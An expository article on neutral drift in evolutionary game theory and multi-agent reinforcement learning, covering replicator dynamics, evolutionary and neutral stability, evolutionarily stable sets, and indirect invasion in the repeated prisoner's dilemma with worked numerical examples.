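# Neutral drift and population dynamics in multi-agent learning

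## Populations, equal payoffs and stability: the basic ideas

In multi-agent learning, neutral drift is change in a population of strategies, or in a learning agent's parameters, that is not caused by differences in payoff. Biologists use "drift" for chance changes in the make-up of a population. The idea also applies to any system in which several agents adapt at once and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. If some strategies earn exactly the same payoff, neither natural selection nor a reward-driven learning rule favours one of them over another, so the proportion of agents using each can change. This often has no further effect, but two strategies that earn the same against the present population may perform very differently against a new strategy. How many agents use each one then matters a good deal.

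The mathematics comes from evolutionary game theory, which developed in the 1970s from the study of animal conflict. Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which an agent adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards. Researchers in that field adopted the mathematics because several standard learning rules reduce to the same equations when the learning steps are very small.

### A population of policies

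A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation. The model is a very large population whose members each follow one policy from a fixed list and meet in random pairs. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the payoff matrix $A$ is what policy $i$ earns against policy $j$. The population state $x$ lists the fraction of the population that follows each policy. The expected payoff of a strategy $p$ against a population in state $x$ is $u(p,x) = p \cdot Ax$.

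*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses the hawk–dove game to explain evolutionary ideas to reinforcement learning researchers. In its version, two animals contest a resource worth 2. Two hawks fight, and injury has a payoff of −4, so each expects (2 − 4)/2 = −1. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole resource, and two doves share it.

| Payoff to the row policy | against Hawk | against Dove |
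|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

The replicator equation describes how the shares change. Each policy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,[(Ax)_i - x \cdot Ax]$$

With 20% hawks, a hawk earns 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 = 1.4 and a dove earns 0.8, for an average of 0.92. The hawks' share therefore grows at the rate 0.2 × (1.4 − 0.92) = 0.096 per unit of time. Growth stops when hawks make up half the population, because both policies then earn 0.5.

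Two features of the equation matter for drift. First, the factor $x_i$ keeps a policy with a share of zero at zero, so new policies must come from outside, through mutation or further training. Second, when every policy present earns the same payoff, every bracket is zero and the equation predicts no change in shares.

### Three kinds of tie

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no single player can gain by changing strategy. For a population in state $x$ this means

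$$u(x,x) \ge u(y,x) \quad \text{for every strategy } y.$$

The inequality allows ties, and what happens after a tie depends on how the newcomers fare against each other. Suppose a mutant strategy $y$ enters with a small share $\varepsilon$. In their review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Szabó and Fáth write the residents' advantage over the mutants as

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,[u(x,x) - u(y,x)] + \varepsilon\,[u(x,y) - u(y,y)].$$

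While mutants are rare, the first bracket dominates because nearly every opponent is a resident. The second bracket, which covers the rare meetings with mutants, matters only if the first is exactly zero.

A strategy $x$ is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if it earns strictly more than every mutant strategy that is rare enough. So $x$ must be a Nash equilibrium, and $u(x,y) > u(y,y)$ must hold for any other strategy $y$ with $u(y,x) = u(x,x)$. A neutrally stable strategy (NSS) meets the same conditions with $\ge$ in place of $>$. Weibull (2012), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, notes that some writers call this weaker property weak evolutionary stability and that people sometimes confuse the terms.

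The half-and-half mixture in hawk–dove is an ESS even though every strategy ties with it in the first bracket, because hawks, doves and all mixtures of the two earn 0.5 against it. Stability therefore depends on the second bracket. If a mutant plays hawk with probability $p$, the mixture earns $2(p - \tfrac12)^2$ more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself, which is positive for every $p$ other than one half.

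Suppose there are two strategies, X and Y, and all four entries of the payoff matrix are 1. In a population of X, a Y player earns 1 against the residents, as they do against each other. The second bracket is 1 − 1 = 0, so X passes the weak test but fails the strict one, which makes it an NSS but not an ESS. Y is a neutral mutant, a newcomer that earns exactly what the residents earn, both against them and against itself. Every mixture of X and Y is a rest point of the replicator equation.

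Selection can also favour the mutant when there is a tie in the first bracket. Weibull gives a three-strategy game with the payoff rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). The first and third strategies are both best replies to the first, each earning 1. Against the third strategy, the first earns 0 and the third earns 1. If residents play the first strategy and mutants play the third, selection favours the mutants from the start, so a tie against residents does not by itself make a mutant neutral.

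Neutral mutants can link many population states into a neutral set, which is a connected set of states where no strategy present has a payoff advantage. If we add a third policy to hawk–dove that tosses a coin between the two behaviours, a population of half hawks and half doves produces the same mix of behaviour as one made up entirely of coin-tossers. So does any population in which the hawks' share plus half the coin-tossers' share equals one half. These populations form a line, and everyone earns 0.5 at every point on it.

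This line is also an evolutionarily stable set (ES set), which is a closed set of strategies that tie with each other and do strictly better than any nearby strategy outside the set. In symbols, each $x$ in the set satisfies $u(x,y) \ge u(y,y)$ for all nearby $y$, and the inequality is strict when $y$ lies outside the set. The population can drift along the line indefinitely. If it is pushed off the line, payoff differences lead it back, usually to a different point.

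### The table and the bowl

A position can be stable in two different senses. A ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a nudge, while a ball on a flat table with some friction moves a little and stays where it stops.

The flat table corresponds to Lyapunov stability. A rest point $x^*$ is Lyapunov stable if every neighbourhood $U$ of $x^*$ contains a neighbourhood $O$ of $x^*$ such that every path that starts in $O$ stays in $U$. The bowl corresponds to asymptotic stability, which also requires a neighbourhood of $x^*$ from which every path converges to $x^*$. Szabó and Fáth point out that convergence alone is not enough, because a path can start near $x^*$ and move far away before converging to it.

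In the game where X and Y tie everywhere, an all-X population is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable. If 3% of the population switches to Y, Y's share stays at 3% under the replicator equation. Lyapunov stability covers only one small shift and the undisturbed motion after it, so it doesn't limit the combined effect of repeated shifts. A hundred small shifts can turn an all-X population into an all-Y one.

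"Neutral" also has a second meaning, easily confused with this one. In dynamical systems, a rest point is neutral if it neither attracts nor repels nearby paths. The standard example is rock-paper-scissors, with a payoff of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Under the replicator equation, the population circles the equal mixture on a closed orbit, along which the product of the three shares stays constant. Garrido-Merchán followed one such orbit numerically from shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. After fifty thousand small steps, the product had moved only from 0.0350 to 0.034995, and the share of rock was 0.419.

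Payoff differences drive that motion. At the starting point rock earns −0.10, paper 0.15 and scissors −0.05, so paper's share grows while the other two shrink. Neutral drift is movement without such differences. The equal mixture also passes the NSS test, since in this game every strategy earns 0 against it and 0 against itself. But it is a single rest point with orbits around it, whereas X and Y have a line of rest points and no orbits. From here on, "neutral" refers to equal payoffs.

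### Cooperators that look alike

The most studied tie occurs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $R$ if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$, where $T > R > P > S$. In a single round, defecting therefore gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. After each round the game continues with probability $\delta$, the continuation probability, so its expected length is $1/(1-\delta)$ rounds.

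Three strategies are enough to start with. ALLC always cooperates and ALLD always defects. Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and afterwards repeats the opponent's previous move. With $R = 3$, $S = 0$, $T = 4$, $P = 1$ and $\delta = 0.75$, the values in a simulation study called *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game lasts four rounds on average. Multiplying the expected totals by $1 - \delta$ puts them on the scale of a single round:

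| Payoff to the row strategy | against TFT | against ALLC | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| ALLC | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| ALLD | 1.75 | 4 | 1 |

The four entries for TFT and ALLC follow the same pattern as the X and Y game, with 3 in place of 1. An observer who watched only these two strategies play could not tell them apart, because neither ever defects. If another player defected, TFT would defect in response, whereas ALLC would keep cooperating.

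### Measuring how open a population is

Exploitability puts a number on that difference. It is the largest gain that a newcomer could make by replying optimally to the present population:

$$u(b,x) - u(x,x), \quad \text{where } b \text{ is a best reply to } x.$$

Exploitability is zero exactly when $x$ is a Nash equilibrium. In the rock-paper-scissors population above, the average payoff is 0 and the best reply, paper, earns 0.15, so the exploitability is 0.15. The average reward stays at zero throughout the same orbit, which is why Garrido-Merchán recommends using exploitability, not the reward curve, to check whether training has converged.

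Work on two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, often uses the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best reply. This sum is sometimes called NashConv. If the game is symmetric and both players use the same policy $x$, the two gains are equal and the sum is twice the exploitability defined above. Some authors halve the sum before they report it, so figures from different papers can differ by a factor of two for the same policies.

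In any mix of TFT and ALLC, everyone earns 3, but exploitability depends on the mix. If ALLC has share $c$ and TFT the rest, a single ALLD player would earn 1.75 + 2.25$c$, which exceeds 3 once $c$ passes 5/9, or about 56%. If ALLD is the only threat, exploitability is zero up to that point and then rises, reaching 1 when everyone plays ALLC.

A subtler newcomer can gain an advantage at a lower share of ALLC, $c$. It defects in the first round, cooperates in the second, and from then on defects only against partners who did not retaliate. It earns 2.6875 against TFT and 3.8125 against ALLC, so it earns more than the residents once $c$ passes 5/18, about 28%. The measured exploitability of a population therefore depends on which replies the search covers, and it is too low if the search misses the best one.

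### What moves a tied population

Selection does not act between strategies with equal payoffs, and two results about what can happen to the population then seem to conflict. Bomze and Weibull (1995), in *Does Neutral Stability Imply Lyapunov Stability?*, state that a neutrally stable strategy (NSS) is Lyapunov stable under the replicator equation when players meet in pairs. García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, show that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a high enough continuation probability, every equilibrium has a neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage, a route known as indirect invasion. The first result concerns an infinite population after one small perturbation. Training runs have finitely many agents, finite batches of experience and repeated perturbations, and how well the replicator equation describes them depends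 on the kind of training.

The match is closest where a training scheme copies successful policies. If agents imitate others with higher payoffs, or if policies are copied in proportion to their payoffs, the shares of the policies are literally a population state. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) writes the replicator equation for these shares, then modifies it to put a lower bound on each, so that no policy dies out. But the equation is usually an infinite-population limit, as *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (2024) explains, and copying in a finite population only approximates it. With a hundred agents, which of two equally good policies leaves more copies depends on chance. The limit removes this randomness, which is the only thing that changes the relative shares of tied policies.

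A single agent that learns from reward can be described as a population by treating the probability of each action as its population share. Cross-learning is one rule for which this correspondence is exact in the limit. An agent that plays action $a$ and receives a payoff $u$ between 0 and 1 raises the probability $\pi(a)$ by $\alpha u(1-\pi(a))$, where $\alpha$ is the step size, and scales the other probabilities down. Börgers and Sarin proved that as $\alpha$ goes to zero, with time rescaled to match, the process converges to the replicator equation over any fixed time interval. Garrido-Merchán sets out this theorem.

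With a finite step size, the same rule drifts. Suppose two actions both pay 1, each has probability 0.5, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The probability of whichever action the agent tries rises to 0.55, and the other falls to 0.45. The average change is zero, but every step moves the policy, and nothing pulls it back to its starting point.

Other learning rules match the replicator equation less closely. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* derives the equation as only a special case of reinforcement learning in continuous time. For one version of Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each action and favours the better ones at a fixed level of randomness, the continuous-time limit contains an extra term that pushes the action probabilities towards equality. This term still acts when the payoffs tie, so the agent does not drift freely. Gradient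 ascent on a neural network's parameters matches the equation even less closely, because one update changes the agent's behaviour in many situations at once, including some where the reward favoured no particular change.

In self-play, a policy learns against itself or its earlier versions. The population is then either a single type or a pool of those versions, and each newly trained version is a mutant. Garrido-Merchán interprets evolutionary stability this way for leagues, which are standing pools of policies that train against one another. In this reading, the pool is the resident and the challenger enters at low frequency. The comparison weakens when a challenger replaces its predecessor outright, because the challenger is then never rare.

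The stability test also changes when two separate learners fill different roles, such as buyer and seller. A mutant buyer never meets another buyer, so the second bracket of the test disappears, and meetings between buyers can no longer break a tie against the mutant. Szabó and Fáth note that only strict equilibria, those without ties, are evolutionarily stable in such games; at other equilibria, selection does not remove a mutant that does as well as the residents, and the composition changes by chance. The textbook chapter *Learning in Multiagent Systems* warns more generally that results about replicator dynamics do not apply directly to systems of learning agents.

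## What is proved for infinite populations

Bomze and Weibull proved that a population at a neutrally stable strategy (NSS) stays close to it after one small disturbance, provided that players meet in pairs. Their short proof also shows why a population can still move far from the NSS without contradicting the theorem.

### The relative-entropy argument

The proof needs a measure of how far the population has moved. For an NSS $x$ and a population state $y$, that measure is the relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

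$$H(y) = \sum_{i:\,x_i>0} x_i \ln\frac{x_i}{y_i}$$

$H$ is zero when $y = x$ and positive otherwise. If $x$ is a population of tit-for-tat (TFT) players only, $H$ is minus the logarithm of TFT's share of $y$, so it equals 0.03 when that share is 97% and 0.69 when it is 50%.

Under the replicator equation, $\ln y_i$ changes at the rate $(Ay)_i - y \cdot Ay$. The relative entropy therefore changes at the rate

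$$\dot{H} = -\sum_i x_i\,[(Ay)_i - y \cdot Ay] = -[u(x,y) - u(y,y)].$$

The last bracket is strategy $x$'s payoff against the current population minus the population's average payoff. Milchtaich notes in *Static Stability in Games* (2017) that in pairwise games with finitely many strategies, $x$ is an NSS exactly when this bracket is zero or positive at every state near $x$. So $H$ cannot grow near an NSS.

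Lyapunov stability follows. A small enough ball around $x$ lies inside the region where the bracket is never negative. On the surface of this ball, the relative entropy $H$ has a minimum $m > 0$. A population that starts close enough to $x$ has $H < m$. Since $H$ cannot rise to $m$, the population never reaches the surface.

At an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) the bracket is strictly positive at every nearby state other than $x$, so $H$ keeps falling and the population returns. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) shows the converse for mixtures that contain every strategy. Such a mixture is an ESS if relative entropy falls in this way around it. For games with only one rest point that contains every strategy, *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (Chen, Yi and Ma, 2026) determines the sign of the bracket from a matrix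 built from the payoffs. If the matrix is positive definite, the mixture is an ESS. If it is only positive semi-definite, the mixture is Lyapunov stable, and if it is zero, $H$ never changes, as on the closed orbits of rock-paper-scissors.

Learning algorithms take steps of finite size, and this matters more for an NSS than for an ESS. *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (2020) gives the relative-entropy result at an ESS for the step-by-step replicator equation as well as the continuous one. *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (2016) extends the stability of an ESS to a common learning rule, which multiplies each strategy's share by an exponential function of its payoff and then rescales the shares. With learning rate $\alpha$, one step of that rule changes the relative entropy to

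$$H(y) - \alpha\,u(x,y) + \ln \sum_i y_i\, e^{\alpha (Ay)_i}.$$

Avramopoulos (2018), in *On incremental deployability*, uses the fact that this is a convex function of $\alpha$. A convex curve never falls below its tangent, and the tangent at $\alpha = 0$ has slope $-[u(x,y) - u(y,y)]$. At an ESS the slope is negative, so a small enough step brings the population closer. Where $u(x,y) = u(y,y)$, the tangent is flat, so no step can reduce $H$. The step then changes nothing if all strategies present earn the same payoff, and otherwise takes the population further from $x$, as in rock-paper-scissors. Neutral stability in continuous time therefore does not guarantee stability for an algorithm with a fixed learning rate.

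### Repeated pushes

The argument bounds $H$ from above after a disturbance, but $H$ does not fall again while the strategies present earn equal payoffs. Suppose that 1% of an all-TFT population switches to unconditional cooperation (ALLC). $H$ rises from 0 to 0.01 and stays there. After 56 such switches, ALLC has 56% of the population and $H$ is 0.82, although the theorem held after each one. Heller (2013) cites the theorem in *Stability and Trembles in Extensive-form Games* with the qualification that a sequence of small perturbations may take the population away from an NSS.

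The theorem also does not give the size of the neighbourhood in which it holds. Two states on the same tie can both be neutrally stable, even if one has a wide margin and the other is so close to an unstable state that a push of half a percentage point moves the population outside the neighbourhood.

Games with several moves rarely have an ESS. Heller explains that two strategies can act identically in every situation that arises when the residents play each other, and differ only in situations that never come up, so neither earns more than the other. TFT and ALLC are such a pair, since they differ only in their response to a defection. Neutral stability is therefore often the strongest form of stability a strategy can have in these games.

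### Why the theorem needs pairs

The formula for $\dot{H}$ also holds when more than two players meet at a time, where $u(x,y)$ is now the payoff to $x$ against several opponents drawn from the population. However, the preceding step, which derives the inequality $u(x,y) \ge u(y,y)$ from the definition of stability, can fail.

The definition applies to one mutant at a time. Each mutant has an invasion barrier, a share of the population below which it does no better than the residents. The inequality must hold at every nearby state, which requires a single barrier that works for all mutants.

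In a pairwise game, such a barrier exists. If a mutant has probability $\alpha$ of playing something other than a best reply to the residents, its loss against residents is at least a constant times $\alpha$. Its possible gain from meeting other mutants is at most another constant times $\alpha$, because a mutant that always plays a best reply gains nothing from such meetings. The barrier depends on the ratio of loss to gain, in which $\alpha$ cancels, so it cannot shrink towards zero as the mutant comes closer to a best reply.

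With four players this can break down. Milchtaich gives a game with three strategies in which everyone earns zero when all the opponents play the first. Consider a mutant that plays the second strategy with a small probability $a$ and the third otherwise. When mutants have a share $\varepsilon$ of the population, his formula for the residents' advantage has the same sign as

$$2a^2 - 4a\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2.$$

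This is positive for very small $\varepsilon$, but negative when $\varepsilon$ lies between about $0.59a$ and $3.41a$. A mutant with $a$ = 1% therefore beats the residents at population shares between 0.59% and 3.41%, and one with $a$ = 0.1% beats them between 0.059% and 0.341%. Every mutant fails if it is rare enough, so the first strategy is an ESS, but no single share is low enough to make every mutant fail. Milchtaich notes that a theorem Crawford published in 1990 implies that the barrier always exists, but that the theorem's proof contains an error.

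In Milchtaich's game, relative entropy rises at some states arbitrarily close to the ESS, so the proof fails. This does not show that the population moves away from the ESS. Bomze and Weibull give a different example, with payoffs more general than in pairwise games, in which an ESS is not Lyapunov stable.

They fix this by assuming the inequality directly. A strategy $x$ is strongly unbeatable if $u(x,y) \ge u(y,y)$ at every state $y$ in some neighbourhood of $x$, and strongly uninvadable if the inequality is strict whenever $y \ne x$. Strong unbeatability implies Lyapunov stability and strong uninvadability implies asymptotic stability, by the entropy argument above. In pairwise games with finitely many strategies, the two conditions are equivalent to NSS and ESS respectively.

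Bukowski and Miękisz (2004), in *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games*, include the common barrier in their definition of an ESS, which makes every ESS asymptotically stable. In a pairwise game, an ESS that contains every strategy attracts every population in which all strategies are present. This need not hold in larger groups, even with the common barrier. Bukowski and Miękisz construct a four-player game with two strategies in which the first strategy is stable at both 25% and 75% of the population. The population moves to one or the other depending on which side of 50% it starts.

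Continuous actions, such as a price or the force applied to a joint, also make it difficult to define a small disturbance. Milchtaich gives an example where a player who chooses $x$ against an opponent who chooses $y$ earns $-2x^2 + 3xy$. Zero is the only best reply to zero. But if more than two-thirds of the population moves to 0.1 and the rest stays at zero, the players at 0.1 earn more than those at zero. Each of them has changed its action only slightly, but the change in population shares is large.

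*Evolutionary Stability of Polymorphic Population States in Continuous Games* (2016) proves that strong unbeatability still gives Lyapunov stability for mixtures of finitely many actions when disturbances are measured by changes in population shares. The earlier results may not hold if small shifts in everyone's action count as small disturbances. *Evolutionary Games on Infinite Strategy Sets* (Anderson, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Oechssler and Riedel in which even a strict Nash equilibrium can be unstable, although every finite-action approximation of the game is stable.

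### Sets that are stable as a whole

Thomas introduced evolutionarily stable sets (ES sets) in *On evolutionarily stable sets* (1985) to address whether a tie is stable as a whole when a population can drift along it. Each member $x$ of such a set satisfies $u(x,y) \ge u(y,y)$ for every nearby $y$, with strict inequality when $y$ is outside the set. Weibull states that an ES set is asymptotically stable as a set under the replicator equation.

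An example is the hawk–dove game with a third policy that tosses a coin to choose between hawk and dove. Let $p$ be the probability that a random member of the population plays hawk, counting each coin-tosser as half a hawk. For any point $x$ on the line $p = \tfrac12$, the bracket in the entropy formula equals $2(p - \tfrac12)^2$. The relative entropy from every point on the line therefore falls as long as the population is off the line. A population on the line does not change, so these relative entropies stay constant.

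Suppose the population has 40% hawks, 40% doves and 20% coin-tossers, and half of the doves turn into hawks, so the shares become 60%, 20% and 20%. The product of the hawks' and doves' shares, divided by the square of the coin-tossers' share, is now 3, and the replicator equation keeps it constant. The population therefore settles back on the line at 38.8% hawks, 38.8% doves and 22.4% coin-tossers, with more coin-tossers than before.

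The line as a whole is asymptotically stable, but no single point on it is, because a population pushed along the line stays on it and is not driven back to where it started. Thomas's companion paper, *Evolutionarily stable sets in mixed-strategist models* (1985), applies the idea to populations whose members can each randomise. For an important class of these models, the ES sets consist of exactly the states at which all possible behaviours are equally successful. Drift within such a set changes who randomises and by how much, but not the mix of behaviour that a newcomer faces.

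### A tie that is only partly safe

TFT and ALLC tie in a different way. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before and a continuation probability of 0.75, everyone in a mix of the two earns 3 per round. If ALLC has share $c$, a rare unconditional defector (ALLD) earns $1.75 + 2.25c$, so it does better than they do when $c$ is above 5/9, or about 56%. These numbers and the ones that follow are calculated from the payoffs, not taken from a published study.

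With only these three strategies, every mixture in which ALLC's share $c$ is below 5/9 is an NSS. ALLD earns $1.25 - 2.25c$ less than the residents, which is 0.8 when ALLC has 20% and 0.125 when it has 50%. At exactly 5/9, the mixture is still a Nash equilibrium but no longer an NSS, because ALLD ties with the residents and earns 1 against itself, while they earn only 1/3 against it.

Crossing 5/9 does not have to be fatal. While defectors are present, TFT earns more than ALLC, because a defector can exploit it only once. Let $r$ be the ratio of ALLC to TFT and $q$ the ratio of ALLD to TFT. Solving the replicator equation gives

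$$q = 5 - r + C\,r^{-1/3},$$

where the constant $C$ depends on the starting point. If a tiny share of ALLD enters when ALLC has 70%, it grows to about 19% of the population. By then TFT has replaced much of ALLC and the defectors start to lose ground. They dwindle towards zero, and the population returns to the tie with ALLC at about 32%. This recovery is possible only while $r$ is below 5 at the start, which corresponds to an ALLC share of 5/6, or 83%. Beyond that, too little TFT is left and ALLD takes over completely.

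The subtler new strategy, the prober, defects once, cooperates once and then defects only against partners who did not retaliate. It does better than ALLD at lower shares of ALLC.

- Against TFT it earns 4, then 0, then 3 in every later round: 0.25 × 4 + 0.1875 × 0 + 0.5625 × 3 = 2.6875.
- Against ALLC it earns 4, then 3, then 4 in every later round: 0.25 × 4 + 0.1875 × 3 + 0.5625 × 4 = 3.8125.

Its threshold is 5/18, or about 28%, so the population that recovered from ALLD at 32% is still open to the prober.

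Neither of these newcomers can reveal exploitability above 5/9. A double defector defects in the first two rounds and then treats its partner as the prober does. It earns 2.453 against TFT and 4 against ALLC. The table gives the exploitability along the tie for three lists of possible newcomers, and the bars plot the last column, with each block representing 0.05.

| Share of ALLC | ALLD only | ALLD and prober | Any strategy | Plot |
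|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 30% | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | █ |
| 40% | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | ███ |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | █████ |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.38 | ████████ |
| 70% | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.54 | ███████████ |
| 80% | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.69 | ██████████████ |
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.85 | █████████████████ |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | ████████████████████ |

No newcomer can profit when $c$ is below 5/18, as long as the residents are only TFT and ALLC. A newcomer must defect to earn more than 3. Waiting to defect does not help, because both residents cooperate until then and the newcomer cannot tell which one it has met. After the first defection, it must choose its next move before it sees whether the partner retaliates. When $c$ is below 5/9, the better choice is to cooperate, as the prober does.

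Longer games raise the threshold for ALLD and lower it for the prober. With a continuation probability of 0.99, or a hundred rounds on average, ALLD gains only when ALLC exceeds 66%, but the prober gains once ALLC exceeds 2%. In a long game, the prober loses little from a failed probe and benefits from a successful one for many rounds. If we tested only ALLD, we might conclude that longer games make this population safer.

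So the strategies that can appear determine both which part of the tie is safe and whether the tie is an ES set. If TFT and ALLC were the only possible strategies, the whole line would be an ES set. Once ALLD can appear, no ES set contains any point on the line. Two neighbouring mixtures on the line earn 3 against each other and against themselves, so the inequality between them is never strict, and an ES set that contained one would have to contain the other. Since the set must also be closed, it would have to extend to 100% ALLC, which cannot be in an ES set because it is not a Nash equilibrium. Ending the set at a safe share of ALLC, say 20%, doesn't work either, because nothing would bring back a population pushed along the line to 21%.

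Other neutral mutants can shrink the safe part further without changing the share of ALLC. One example is a strategy that plays TFT for ten rounds and then cooperates unconditionally, which gets a payoff of 3 against both residents. In a population with 20% ALLC, 20% of this strategy and 60% TFT, defecting in the first round lowers a mutant's payoff, because only one partner in five fails to retaliate. But if the mutant waits until round eleven to defect, two partners in five fail to retaliate. Its expected gain is only 0.008 per round, since few games last that long, but selection favours any strategy with a positive gain.

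## What is proved for finite populations

In a finite population of tit-for-tat (TFT) players and unconditional cooperators (ALLC), both strategies earn the same payoff, so their proportions drift by chance alone. A short calculation gives the probability that ALLC becomes common enough for a defector to profit.

### How far a neutral mutant spreads

Most of the theory uses one of two models of copying. The more popular one is the Moran process, described in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025). At each step, one individual reproduces and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. The chance of reproducing is proportional to fitness, which rises with payoff. In the Wright–Fisher process, the whole population is replaced at once. Each of the $N$ members of the new generation independently draws a parent, with probability proportional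 to the parent's payoff. In genetic algorithms, the same procedure is called roulette-wheel selection.

Suppose $k$ of the $N$ individuals play a neutral mutant strategy, so everyone has the same fitness. In a Moran step, the number of mutants rises by one if a mutant reproduces and a resident dies, which has probability $(k/N)(1 - k/N)$. It falls by one with the same probability. In the Wright–Fisher process, each of the $N$ newborns has a mutant parent with probability $k/N$, so the expected number of mutants in the next generation is again $k$. In both models, the expected share of mutants therefore stays at $k/N$ over time.

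This determines the probability $\rho$ that a single mutant takes over. Without further mutation, one of the two strategies eventually disappears, so the mutant's share ends at 1 with probability $\rho$ and at 0 otherwise. The expected final share is therefore $\rho$. It must equal the starting share, so

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}.$$

The same reasoning gives the probability that the mutant ever reaches a share $s$ smaller than 1. When the mutant first either dies out or reaches $s$, its expected share is $s$ times this probability. That must also equal $1/N$, so the probability is $1/(sN)$. The result is exact for the Moran process if $sN$ is a whole number, because the number of mutants changes by one at a time. In a Wright–Fisher population, the share can jump past $s$, which makes the probability slightly lower.

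Most neutral mutants disappear quickly. In a large Wright–Fisher population, 37% of them leave no offspring at all in the first generation. For those that do reach $s$, the standard diffusion approximation gives a mean time, in Wright–Fisher generations, of

$$2N\left[1 + \frac{1-s}{s}\ln(1-s)\right].$$

The Moran process takes half as long, if $N$ births count as one generation.

The table shows the results of both formulas for a single ALLC mutant in a population of TFT players. The payoffs and the continuation probability of 0.75 are the same as before, and the two population sizes are those simulated in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

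| Share of ALLC | What becomes possible | Chance, N = 512 | Chance, N = 1,024 | Generations, N = 512 | Generations, N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/18 | the prober gains | 0.70% | 0.35% | 160 | 320 |
| 5/9 | unconditional defection (ALLD) gains | 0.35% | 0.18% | 360 | 720 |
| 5/6 | ALLD takes over completely | 0.23% | 0.12% | 660 | 1,310 |
| 1 | no TFT is left | 0.20% | 0.10% | 1,020 | 2,050 |

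Doubling the population halves each chance and doubles each waiting time. Drift is easy to see once both strategies are common. When TFT and ALLC have equal shares, each share typically changes by 2.2 percentage points in one Wright–Fisher generation if $N$ is 512, and by 1.6 points if $N$ is 1,024.

### Drift first, then selection

An indirect invasion combines this drift with selection. Selection removes a single ALLD player from a population of TFT players, but the share of ALLC rises and falls by chance. If that share is above 5/9 when an ALLD mutant appears, selection favours the mutant.

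A defector's chance of spreading also depends on the size of its advantage. In the Wright–Fisher process, the descendants of a single ALLD player have about a 6% chance of escaping early extinction if ALLC makes up 60% of the population, and about a 45% chance if ALLC makes up all of it. (Both figures assume that reproduction follows expected payoffs.) A neutral mutant has only a 0.2% chance of taking over a population of 512. At 60% ALLC, defectors that survive the early stage still tend to decline later, because TFT recovers while defectors are common.

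García and Traulsen show this sequence in a simulated population of 20 with the strategies TFT, ALLC and ALLD. The population spends much of its time where TFT and ALLC are tied, and defection spreads once drift has made ALLC common enough.

A population can leave defection in the same way. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a route through two variants of TFT. Suspicious tit-for-tat (STFT) defects in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Cooperate-tit-for-tat (CTFT) cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent's previous move. With the payoffs used here, the three strategies earn the following amounts per round.

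| Payoff to the row strategy | against ALLD | against STFT | against CTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 1 | 1 | 2.31 |
| STFT | 1 | 1 | 3.25 |
| CTFT | 0.56 | 2.25 | 3 |

STFT is a neutral mutant of ALLD, since neither strategy ever cooperates first. CTFT loses payoff by cooperating with ALLD, but its opening move makes STFT cooperate from the second round on. If STFT has share $s$ and ALLD has the rest, a rare CTFT player earns $0.5625 + 1.6875s$, which exceeds the residents' payoff of 1 once $s$ passes 7/27, or about 26%. When $N$ is 512, the descendants of a single STFT mutant reach that share by drift with a probability of 0.75%.

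Under the replicator equation, ALLD then dies out. CTFT does not take over, because STFT exploits CTFT's first move and earns 3.25 against it. The population settles at five CTFT players for every STFT player, with an average payoff of 2.875, close to the 3 that full cooperation earns.

### Which ties are safe

Van Veelen turned this distinction into a definition in *Robustness against indirect invasions* (2012). A strategy is robust against indirect invasions if no mutant has a selective advantage over it or over any strategy that can be reached from it through a chain of neutral mutants. The half-and-half mixture in the hawk–dove game with coin-tossers is robust because every population on the line of ties resists all newcomers. TFT is not robust, since ALLC is a neutral mutant of TFT and ALLD has an advantage over ALLC.

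For symmetric games with finitely many pure strategies, van Veelen proved that a strategy is robust in this sense exactly when it belongs to a minimal evolutionarily stable set (ES set), one that contains no smaller ES set. That set consists of the strategy and all its direct and indirect neutral mutants.

One direction of the equivalence has a short proof. Suppose that $x$ belongs to an ES set and $y$ is a neutral mutant of $x$. In a population of $x$ with a little $y$ mixed in, everyone gets the same payoff, so $x$ has no strict advantage over the mixture. Members of an ES set must have a strict advantage over every nearby strategy outside the set, so the mixture must be in the set. Repeating this step shows that the set also contains $y$, and then the neutral mutants of $y$. Every member of an ES set is neutrally stable, so no newcomer has an advantage anywhere along this chain.

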